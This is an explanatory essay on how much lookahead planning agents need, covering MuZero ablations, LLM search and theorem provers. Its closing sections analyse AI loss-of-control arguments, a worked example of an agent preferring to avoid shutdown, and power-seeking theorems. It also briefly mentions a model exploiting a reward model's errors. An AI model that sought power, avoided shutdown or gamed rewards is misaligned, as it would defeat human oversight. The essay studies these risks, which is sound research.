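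The simulator made no errors, but the planner could draw only a limited number of samples from it, and a deeper tree spreads those samples more thinly. So even with an exact model, searching deeper can make decisions worse if the planner doesn't also get more computing time.

### How much lookahead common tasks need

In some tasks, an agent loses little by planning only a few steps ahead. If its actions don't affect which states come next, it can take the largest immediate reward at each step, even with a discount horizon of 1,000 steps. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit the loss from shallow planning when the model is accurate.

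In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tried to measure how much lookahead real benchmarks require, to explain why deep reinforcement learning works well on some tasks and fails on others. Their measure of a task's difficulty, the *effective horizon*, is different from the task's length and the discount horizon, and only loosely resembles lookahead depth.

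The definition uses a simple algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which settles the actions for a task one at a time:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that follow the sequence and then continue with random actions to the end.
3. Average the total reward for each sequence, and fix the first action of the best one.
4. Move to the next step and repeat.

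With A actions and a task length of T steps, GORP uses T²Aᵏm simulated steps. Let mₖ be the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives it at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is the smallest value, over all choices of k, of

k + log_A(mₖ)

The base-A logarithm converts the number of random episodes into an equivalent number of search steps. With three actions, playing 81 episodes per sequence takes as much computation as searching four steps deeper, because 3⁴ = 81. If GORP can solve such a task with k = 1 and m = 81, the effective horizon is at most 5. If the task is 50 steps long, GORP would need 607,500 simulated steps, while trying every action sequence could take around 10²⁵.

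A long delay before a reward isn't necessarily an obstacle, because the random episodes continue to the end. Suppose every correct action earns a point, but the agent receives all its points at the end. Episodes that begin with a correct action still score higher on average, so the effective horizon is short. But if only one sequence of actions in a 20-step task earns anything, and the agent has three actions to choose from at each step, a random episode finds that sequence about once in 3.5 billion attempts. The effective horizon is then about as long as the task.

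Laidlaw and colleagues computed the measure for 155 environments without randomness: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of generated video games, and 33 small grid worlds. They shortened some tasks so that a program could list every state, and the lengths ranged from 10 to 200 steps. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action that would be best if all its later actions were random. PPO, the model-free method from the drone experiments, was much more likely to succeed in these environments than in the rest.

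| Is one step of lookahead with random play afterwards enough? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

The effective horizon also predicted how much experience the learners needed. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual amounts was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. For a worst-case formula based only on task length and the number of actions, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.15.

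For both methods, the effective horizon correctly predicted 86% of the time whether a learner would succeed within five million steps. That is less impressive for DQN, which solved 117 of the 155 environments, so always guessing "success" would be right 75% of the time. Two older measures reached 85% for DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the cut-off between success and failure that worked best on these same environments.

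In the follow-up *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by giving each environment a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. One step of lookahead followed by random play was still nearly optimal in more than half of the environments. A learning algorithm that approximated at most five steps of lookahead solved 69 of them, while PPO solved 96 and DQN solved 76. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

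These results suggest that many standard benchmarks need very little deep search, which helps explain why model-free learning does so well on them. They don't show that deep search would succeed on the others. When the effective horizon is long, GORP would also need a huge number of simulations, and a planner would need a good value function or a better way of exploring. The effective horizon is hard to use in advance, because computing it requires a complete table of the task. It also doesn't account for generalisation, where a network applies what it learned in one state to similar ones.

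### Searching at decision time or during training

Decision-time and background planning end up equally good with exact tables and a good enough model. Alver and Precup expected decision-time planning to do at least as well as background planning when neural networks are used, and better in some conditions.

Decision-time planning can have an advantage over background planning when the model starts out inaccurate. The model's early errors get into a background planner's value network and may do lasting damage, whereas the decision-time planners studied train their value networks only on real experience.

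The other condition is that the task changes. A decision-time planner can improve on its value network by searching in the new situation, while a background planner can't improve until it trains again. Even then, its model at first keeps generating experience that resembles the old task.

Alver and Precup tested this on small grid worlds with two agents that had the same networks and learning method and differed only in how they planned. On four grids with a fixed task, the decision-time planner did at least as well as the background planner. It sometimes stayed ahead even after the background planner's model had become good enough to plan with, which fits the idea of lasting damage. They also trained both agents to cross fields of lava and tested them on transposed layouts, some with more lava and some with less. The decision-time planner did clearly better on all of these.

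The comparison included only learned models, not given simulators, and did not account for computing time. An exact simulator produces no faulty experience, so it removes the first disadvantage of background planning. Searching should still have an advantage in unfamiliar situations, as long as the simulator covers them.

### Conditions that favour depth

Deep lookahead is most likely to be worth its cost in the following conditions:

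- An action looks good now but leads into a trap. Suppose a move earns 1 immediately and costs 10 four steps later, and the value function doesn't reflect the danger. A four-step search counts only the gain, while a five-step search includes the loss and avoids the move.
- Rewards are sparse but within reach of the search. With five actions, a planner can check all 3,125 sequences of five steps and be sure of finding a reward among them. If the reward is 20 steps away and nothing points towards it, exhaustive search is hopeless as well.
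- The value function is weak, for example because training was short or the agent is in a situation unlike any it trained on.
- The goal changes often, which leaves the value function out of date. With γ = 0.9 and a steady reward at every step, 20 simulated steps scored with the new reward account for 88% of the discounted total, so the outdated estimate has limited influence.
- There is an opponent. When an agent acts alone, it may rarely reach the states where its value function is most wrong. A strong opponent will steer the game towards positions that the agent misjudges, which makes the worst case more relevant. Searching through the opponent's replies can expose some of these errors before the agent commits to a move.
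- There is time to think, so the planner can run enough simulations to make use of the extra depth.

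## What happens when planning is removed or cut short

A direct way to measure what planning contributes is to remove parts of a planner and see how far its scores fall. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) did this with MuZero, the DeepMind agent that searches with a learned model. Stronger agents have appeared since, but the experiments are still useful because they changed one part of the same agent at a time.

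### Taking MuZero apart

MuZero uses search for three purposes: to produce the targets that the policy network learns to match, to choose moves in training games (which determines the data the agent learns from), and to choose moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues built versions that used search for only some of these purposes. They scored each version on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%, and took the median over eight tasks.

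| Version | Search sets the targets | Search chooses training moves | Search chooses test moves | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Targets only | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data only | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Targets and data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Using search for either targets or data alone added 20 points or slightly more to the one-step version, and using it for both added about 44. Also searching at the moment of acting added another 10.

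The 90.3% is evidence for amortisation, because the network had learned from searches, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without a model. The one-step version tests that more directly, and it lost more than half of the score. Even this version isn't completely model-free, since it uses its model to compare actions one step ahead when it computes targets. But the result may understate how well model-free learning can perform, because Hamrick and colleagues tuned their settings for full MuZero and reused them for the other versions. R2D2, a purpose-built model-free agent, came close to MuZero's median score in Atari.

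The results for individual tasks vary a good deal more than the medians suggest. All scores are percentages of full MuZero's.

| Task | Targets only | Data only | Targets and data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot (swing a two-link pendulum upright) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (make a simulated body run) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (make a simulated body stand) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
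| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a simplified version with generated mazes) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |

Acrobot and Go are clear exceptions to the finding that search matters little when the agent acts. In Go, the network alone won 40% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays at strong amateur level, while full MuZero won 72%. These two tasks lower the mean score for "targets and data" to 81%, well below the median.

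The raw Sokoban results are also less reassuring. The network alone solved 85% of puzzles and full MuZero solved 97%, so the network alone failed five times as often. A few steps of lookahead probably help in Sokoban because a single bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

On Acrobot, the version that used search only for targets learned nothing, probably because its model was poor. The same version began to earn rewards once Hamrick and colleagues also trained its model to reconstruct the agent's observations.

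### Shallow trees and exact simulators

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search tree during training to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, then tested the resulting networks without search. In most tasks the limit made little difference. Two steps were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

Deeper search trees produced better networks in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, with a nearly perfect correlation in Go, but worse ones in Minipacman. The number of simulations mattered more consistently than depth. All eight tasks needed some search during training, although two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms. Pacman well, and too many simulations lowered the score in many tasks.

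Searching longer after training mostly didn't improve results enough to justify the extra computation. On the seven tasks other than Go, Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, although most had trained with 50 or fewer. Performance improved slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but worsened on Minipacman, and the median score across tasks was 4.7 points below the ordinary agent's.

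Errors in the learned model could explain that fall, so they repeated the test with the true simulator. The median gain over the ordinary agent was only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with a score that more than doubled at 625 simulations, but in that game the simulator revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the agent couldn't work out from the few screen frames it received.

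This is some of the best evidence that a more accurate model doesn't always improve planning. However, these agents trained with a learned model and received the exact simulator only afterwards, which greatly limits what the result shows for anyone who starts with one. An agent that searched the exact simulator throughout training might have learned a better network.

The most striking result was that scores fell sharply when Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with *breadth-first search*, even with the true simulator. MCTS concentrates on moves to which the policy network assigns high probability. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before it goes deeper, and their version did not use the policy network and took the action with the highest estimated value. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations amount to looking one step ahead for each action. This was much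 worse than playing the policy network's move without any search.

The value function caused the problem because it was trained mostly on moves that the policy rated as likely, so its estimates for other moves were unreliable. Suppose one of five moves is right, and each of the other four has an independent 20% chance of getting a higher estimate than the right one. A search that picks the move with the highest estimate will then be wrong 59% of the time. MCTS avoids most of these errors because it rarely visits moves to which the policy assigns a low probability.

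This also limits how much search can help in new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the exact simulator helped, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but their scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on that kind of maze. Scores started to fall at 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the exact simulator. Alver and Precup's decision-time planner did better than a background planner when the grids changed, but the Minipacman results suggest that such an advantage can be real but small compared with the benefit of more training.

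### Dividing a fixed budget

Hamrick and colleagues held the number of learning steps fixed and didn't count the time an agent spent searching. A developer with a good simulator and limited computing power has to divide computing time between searching and playing games. Longer searches give better training targets but leave time for fewer games.

*Think Neither Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, a 2020 workshop paper by Moerland, Deichler and colleagues, examines how much an agent should plan before each move. The researchers trained an agent based on AlphaGo Zero on three simple control tasks. They gave it a perfect model, so prediction errors couldn't affect the results. For each task, they fixed the total computing time and varied the number of simulations before each move.

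| Task | Total time | Best number of simulations per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 500 seconds | 8 |
| MountainCar (rock a car up a hill) | 150 minutes | 32 |
| RaceCar (steer a car to a ball) | 270 minutes | 32 |

An intermediate amount of search worked best every time. On RaceCar, the agent completed 750 episodes with 16 simulations per move, 332 with 32 and 93 with 128. With 16, the policy network quickly came to favour particular actions strongly, but the behaviour it learned was worse, probably because short searches gave it unreliable training targets. With 128, the agent needed fewer episodes to improve but ran out of training time.

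Moerland and colleagues cite a 2019 theoretical result with the same trade-off. For this family of algorithms, looking d steps ahead reduces the experience needed roughly in proportion to d and increases the computation in the same proportion.

The evidence is thin, with three runs per setting on tasks that are easy by modern standards. Moerland and colleagues suspect that harder problems need more search, which would fit the 800 simulations per move that AlphaZero used in chess. Model error is the usual explanation for why too much planning hurts, but the model in this experiment was exact. Long searches hurt only because they took time the agent could have used to learn.

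### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect their own sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training, and played the snapshots against one another.

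On the 9×9 board he also varied the number of positions in each search during play, from 1 to 512. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well while searching about one-fifteenth as many positions, until it was searching only one.

For example, a program that needs to search 150 positions per move could need only 10 after ten times as much training. If the original training took 3 hours and a search of 150 positions took 1.5 seconds (an invented figure), the extra 27 hours of training would save 1.4 seconds per move, and the time saved would exceed the extra training time after about 69,000 moves. A popular online service would reach that total much sooner than a single player would.

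Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. He attributes the result to a difference in scope: a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up. Training therefore takes more compute to improve any one decision, but the same compute improves the other decisions too.

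Jones's result concerns trading search in training for search in play. Because AlphaZero's method searches during training, the result doesn't show what happens when an agent trains without search. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on this from Hex on a 13×13 board. With search added, a policy trained with PPO, the model-free method from the drone experiments, won between 81.1% and 99.6% of games against the same policy without search. But it lost every game to a heuristic policy, both when neither searched and when both did, so adding search to both didn't make up for the PPO policy's weaker choice of moves.

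### Language models without tree search

A language model generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In one sense it has a perfect world model of its own writing, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. But it lacks a reliable way to predict whether a half-finished solution will turn out to be right. If the breadth-first search result generalises, a perfect world model shouldn't be enough to make tree search useful here.

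*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes an attempt to copy AlphaZero's approach. The team split answers into reasoning steps, used MCTS with a trained value model to find solutions, and then trained the language model and the value model on the results. They hoped repeating this cycle would make both models strong, but they couldn't get it to work at scale.

The first reason they give is the number of possible continuations. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1,200 sequences of two moves, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion sequences of two tokens. The team capped how far the search could extend each node, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second reason is that they couldn't train a value model to judge partial answers accurately enough, and the whole cycle depends on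 that model.

They also tried *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. Steps were hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and the language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

DeepSeek dropped both methods and relied mainly on reinforcement learning with rewards for the final result. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the finished model solved 79.8% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks this training. The team notes that its failures don't prove tree search can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, brings MCTS back into this kind of training.

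Without a search tree, DeepSeek-R1 still does extra computation before it answers by writing out a long *chain of thought*, in which it checks its work, backtracks and tries other approaches. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. One argument for planners was that they can use more computation on hard decisions, while an ordinary network can't. A network that writes out its reasoning can also do this, and DeepSeek-R1 learned from rewards when to do it, with no separate search program.

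Voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts, still raised the AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90% of problems. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions voting and MCTS as possible additions to long reasoning.

### How good the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate an evaluator has to be before tree search pays. One language model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote short programs, and an evaluator judged them. Three methods used those judgements:

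- *Re-ranking* generates a few complete programs and picks the one with the highest score.
- *Iterative correction* revises a complete program over several rounds, guided by the score.
- *Tree search* builds a program one line or clause at a time. It scores each new piece by finishing the program in several ways and judging the results.

They first simulated evaluators of different quality by flipping a fraction of scores based on the correct answers. When the evaluator was right at most 80% of the time, tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to beat both.

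Part of the reason is that tree search relies on the evaluator more often. Re-ranking uses it once, on finished programs. A tree search that must choose the right branch five times in a row, with no chance to recover, succeeds 33% of the time if each choice is 80% reliable, 59% at 90%, and 95% at 99%. Real searches can return to a branch they abandoned, but Chen and colleagues found that theirs seldom did once a wrong partial program had received a high score.

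They then used language models as evaluators and gave them the result of running each program. The table shows the percentage of correct programs on three test sets. Spider and Bird contain database query tasks, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The evaluator was a specially trained CodeLlama for the queries and GPT-3.5 for the mathematics.

| Method | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
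| First answer, no evaluator | 62.3 | 16.0 | 39.4 |
| Re-ranking | 70.3 | 23.7 | 47.6 |
| Iterative correction | 68.0 | 26.3 | 48.4 |
| Tree search | 67.5 | 21.7 | 51.0 |
| Tree search with a perfect evaluator | 76.2 | 29.3 | 73.0 |

With the language-model evaluators, tree search had no statistically significant advantage over re-ranking on any of the three sets. Even with a perfect evaluator, its advantage was significant only on Spider. Tree search was also much slower, taking about 266 seconds per question on Bird, compared with 16 for re-ranking. Because it was so slow, its GSM8K score comes from only 100 problems.

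These models are now old, and the finding that language models judge too poorly for tree search may not hold today. GPT-4 already chose correctly between right and wrong GSM8K programs 94% of the time, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full comparison because of its price. Search should still depend on the quality of its evaluator even if newer models score differently, since the same thing happened to MuZero when breadth-first search relied on its value function alone.

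### Learning when to plan

Language models also act as agents in games and other tasks that take many steps. A common method, called ReAct, has the model reason in writing before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied how often an agent should write a new plan. A plan here is a short text, such as "collect wood, then build a table", that stays in the agent's context until the agent replaces it. The agent doesn't run a simulator, so how often it replans is a separate question from lookahead depth.

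In one study, researchers tested Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on two tasks. One was a search for a target in a network of points, where the agent can see only its surroundings. The other was Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. They told the model to plan at every step, every 2 steps, every 4 steps and so on, or never. On both tasks, the agent did better when it planned at intermediate intervals than when it planned at every step or never. In the search task, it also retraced its path most often when it planned at every step, which suggests that it kept changing its plan.

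Paglieri and colleagues describe the choice as a comparison of benefit and cost. The benefit is

A = E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)]

where c is everything the agent currently knows and V is the total reward it can expect if it follows a given plan. The cost is the sum of the tokens used, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans. The agent should replan only when A is larger than the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fresh plan would add 0.05 to the expected reward just after the last one and 0.4 after a surprise, and that planning costs 0.1. The agent should then keep its plan until something unexpected happens.

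The agent never computes these quantities. Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make the decision by habit. They first had it imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals, then trained it with PPO on the game's rewards, with an optional penalty for each token of planning. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same games with all the plans deleted.

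The copy that learned from plans did better than the one that saw only actions, both after imitation and after reinforcement learning. But without the imitation stage, the agent allowed to plan did worse than the one that wasn't. Planning seems to have helped this model only after it had learned how to plan.

The small trained model slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model, by 0.387 to 0.379, with 85% fewer tokens, but only the small model had practised Crafter. When Paglieri and colleagues raised the penalty for planning, the agent wrote fewer and shorter plans, and its scores barely fell. They think it had begun to plan implicitly within the network. That would be another case of amortisation, although the agent may instead have learned good habits that need no plan. Explicit plans did have one practical advantage, because a person could write them. With human-written plans, the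 agent finished the game by collecting a diamond, which it never did alone.

### Proofs that a computer can check

For language models, the task most like chess is proving theorems in a formal language. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the state is a list of statements left to prove, and an action is a *tactic*, a command that performs one step. Lean either rejects the tactic as invalid or applies it and returns the new list. When the list is empty, the proof is complete and certainly correct. Steps in Lean are well defined and a program can check them, which removes two of the difficulties DeepSeek had with ordinary text.

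Even with an accurate world model, a theorem prover still needs a value function or some other way to tell promising unfinished proofs from hopeless ones. Suppose the goal is to prove "A or B", and only B is true. Lean will accept choosing to prove A as a valid step, but the proof can't be completed from there.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) divides recent provers into tree-search systems, which build a proof line by line and check it in Lean as they go, and whole-proof systems, which write the complete proof before checking it in Lean. The best-known tree-search system is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it as inspired by AlphaZero and trained by reinforcement learning in Lean. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree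 Search* (2026), AlphaProof selects which unfinished proof to extend with a rule like AlphaGo Zero's Q + U.

Generating whole proofs and checking each line as it is written both have plausible advantages. Suppose a proof needs 40 tactics and a system writes each one correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent, a complete proof has a 13% chance of being right on the first attempt, and 16 attempts have an 89% chance of including a correct one. If each tactic is right only 80% of the time, 16 attempts would succeed about 0.2% of the time. Checking each line then becomes much more valuable, because the system could catch an invalid tactic at once and replace it. Generating whole proofs avoids the work of scoring and storing thousands of partial proofs.

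It is hard to say whether whole-proof generation or tree search is more efficient in practice, because papers often report success within a certain number of attempts, and the amount of work in an attempt can vary widely. An attempt may be a single long text for a whole-proof system, or involve hundreds of tactics along many branches for a tree search. A fair comparison would match total computing time, ideally including training.

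*NanoProof* (2026), an open tree-search prover, proved 50.8% of the problems in the test half of MiniF2F, a standard set of competition-style problems, within 16 attempts each. It used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. A tree-search prover can therefore solve a fair number of problems with far less compute than AlphaProof used, but this result doesn't show how well a whole-proof system would have done on the same hardware.

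The two groups are also becoming harder to tell apart. Hilbert, a system described in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, first tries to write a proof directly. If that fails, it writes an outline, has Lean check it, and proves the missing parts separately, splitting them up again if necessary. Each step of such a search may cover many tactics, so the search tree can be shallow even when the proof is long.

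*Compile to Compress* (2026) uses complete proofs as the nodes of its tree. At each step, the system either writes a new proof from scratch or uses Lean's error messages to repair a rejected one. The simplest version chooses what to work from at random among the original problem and all the failed proofs so far. With n nodes, the expected number of fresh attempts and the expected length of the longest chain of repairs both grow only logarithmically with n, so the tree widens and deepens at a similar rate.

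## The argument that unnecessary long-horizon planning adds risk

Hamrick and colleagues found that in most tasks MuZero lost little when its search during training looked only a few steps ahead. If deep planning often adds so little, developers could leave it out and perhaps make their systems safer. The argument goes as follows:

1. Beyond some horizon, planning adds little capability.
2. A longer horizon makes it worthwhile more often for a system to gain resources, avoid shutdown or deceive the people who oversee it.
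3. Developers should leave out anything that adds risk and little capability.
4. So developers should leave out long-horizon planning that a task doesn't need.

### Where the argument changes its meaning

The word "horizon" tends to change its meaning between the claim about capability and the claim about risk.

| Claim | Evidence | Sense of horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning further adds little capability | Experiments that limit a planner's search | Lookahead depth |
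| Planning further adds little capability | The unpredictability of companies, countries and weather | How long a goal takes to play out, which is close to task length |
| A longer horizon adds risk | Theorems about optimal policies | Discount horizon |

Suppose the warehouse robot's designers cut its lookahead from 5 steps to one but keep its discount factor, γ, at 0.99. If the value function is good, the robot works about as well as before and still counts rewards 100 steps away. If those rewards gave it a reason to block its off switch, it still has that reason. Lowering γ to 0.8 would weaken the reason by shrinking the discount horizon to 5 steps, but experiments on lookahead depth don't show how much that would harm the robot's work.

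The argument is sound only if it uses one sense of "horizon" throughout. Applied to the discount horizon, the argument is that rewards beyond a certain distance add little to performance on a task but counting them adds risk, so designers should discount them heavily. Jiang and colleagues' experiments partly support this version, since their planners did best with a discount horizon of less than three steps when they had little data. With an exact model and unlimited computing, though, a shorter discount horizon can never improve the policy and may make it worse.

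### Short-term and long-term goals

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by Barak and Edelman, defends the claim about capability for large real-world goals. It argues against the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and overpower humanity.

Barak and Edelman say that a system has a goal if, in hindsight, pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what it did. A goal is long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world, which would take a long time and involve very many people. Designing a bridge, writing a program to a specification and winning a game of chess are short-term goals, because people can judge the product on its own merits. Leading a company or a country involves long-term goals, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until its results are known. AlphaZero searches many moves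 ahead and doesn't discount later rewards, but its goal is short-term in this sense.

They argue that loss of control can happen only if powerful AI with long-term goals exists and, in several key domains, *only* AI with long-term goals is powerful. They accept the first hypothesis for the sake of argument but doubt the second.

They argue that long-term AI should be compared with people aided by short-term AI, which could write their code, search for security flaws and design their proteins. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. For the second firm to dominate, its AI would have to be much better than the human chief executive at running a company, not only better at engineering.

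Barak and Edelman doubt that planning far ahead would help much, because the world is chaotic. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the present twice as precisely then adds two days of useful forecasts, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely adds only about 20. Far enough ahead, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Heavy computation improves weather forecasts for periods of days to weeks, and Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to behave similarly.

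A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has examined an enormous tree of replies. When a company's plan depends on a long chain of uncertain predictions, at least one of them will probably be wrong. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be more useful as an adviser than as a chief executive. An adviser might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and people could check whether market share rises. An AI chief executive with a strategy too complicated to explain would need a board willing to follow it blindly.

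In a chaotic environment, small errors in a planner's estimate of the current state grow, which limits planning even when its model of the dynamics is exact. A chess program doesn't have this problem because it knows the position exactly. The essay's argument is therefore weakest for tasks with an exact simulator and a known state. Go is also such a task, and search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 Elo points over that of its network alone.

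Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, below economists at 1 and doctors at 1.2. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

This is weak evidence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, pointed out in a response to the essay that executives also need experience and other abilities, and that companies don't select them perfectly. Selecting for several traits at once lowers the average for each one. He thought executives' high pay, if anything, suggested that ability matters a good deal in the job. Edelman agreed that this point might be the weakest in the essay.

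Long horizons may also be hard to train for. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent reaches a reward 10 steps away about 35% of the time, and one 100 steps away about 0.003%. Barak and Edelman concluded that at least some powerful systems would train on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next token. DeepSeek-R1 has since learned from rewards that came only after thousands of tokens, so the obstacle is smaller than it looked in 2022, at least for a model that already solves some of its training problems. But solving a mathematics problem is still a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition.

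### Do resources and technology settle down?

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. She argued that a chaotic system loses all trace of its starting point if it stays within fixed limits, as the weather does. Temperatures in Paris a year from now will be in the usual range whatever happens today. Wealth and technology have no such limits on the scales that matter. They have kept growing for a long time, and someone who gains an early lead may keep it, so an AI could plan better than people over long periods.

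Barak replied that a long-run forecast has a predictable part and a chaotic part, and that a fairly simple rule captures most of the predictable part. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so over a long enough period they lose their advantage. "Reinvest the profits" might work for decades, but a plan that depends on how each competitor responds would soon fail.

Kosoy wanted a more rigorous version of that claim. She argued that processes run on many timescales at once, with the faster ones steering the slower ones. A planner can therefore start from what should happen over decades and work back to the short-term steps that would bring it about.

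The disagreement is about how much a very capable planner could gain over simple rules, and neither of them estimated the amount. Barak's reply is less reassuring about safety than it first appears, because if gathering resources is a simple rule that works, a system can follow it without being better at strategy than people are. The system would then have a reason to start a contest with well-equipped people, even though it might not win.

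### A quick reward or open options

The claim about risk depends on whether longer horizons favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Suppose a robot can either press a button that gives a reward of 1 and switches it off for good, or walk into a hall that gives no reward. The hall leads to three rooms, which give rewards of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 per step for as long as the robot stays.

The best plan through the hall is to go to the room with a reward of 0.2. The plan's total value is 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + 0.2γ³ + … = 0.2γ/(1 − γ).

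| γ | Discount horizon | Press the button | Enter the hall | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 | 0.2 | Button |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 1 | 0.8 | Button |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 | 1.8 | Hall |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1 | 19.8 | Hall |

The robot's choice changes at γ = 5/6, a discount horizon of 6 steps. The robot can choose its room after it enters the hall, so the designers could shuffle the three rewards among the rooms without changing the result. Staying switched on is therefore useful for many goals.

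Lookahead depth separately affects whether the robot avoids shutdown. With γ = 0.9 and no value function, the robot would press the button unless it simulated at least nine steps, but with an accurate value function it would enter the hall after simulating only one. Limiting the search therefore prevents this kind of shutdown avoidance only if the robot has no other estimate of the hall's value.

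### Optimal policies and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked out how general this pattern is. They define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V∗(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V∗(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could earn from state s, and E averages over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

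Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward forever, so its power is 0.5. An agent in a hall with two rooms can choose the better one and stay there, so its power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. With nine rooms, its power is 0.9.

Suppose the agent must choose between shutdown and a hall with nine rooms. If γ = 0, it compares only the rewards of the shutdown state and the hall itself, so shutdown is best half the time. If it maximises its average reward over an endless future, the hall's own reward doesn't matter, and shutdown is best only when it has a higher reward than all nine rooms. This happens 10% of the time, or 1% of the time if there are 99 rooms.

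Turner and colleagues prove versions of this result without assuming that rewards are random. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of the rooms produces a function that makes that room best. With nine rooms there are nine such swaps, so among all the ways of distributing the same rewards, more favour staying on than shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but replacing its score with other reward functions. For most of these, an agent that maximises average reward avoids being caught immediately by a ghost, because the "game over" state offers no further choices.

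The role of the discount factor is less simple in the theorems than in the robot example. One result holds for every γ, but it requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and few environments meet that condition. The result about avoiding shutdown covers many more environments, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1.

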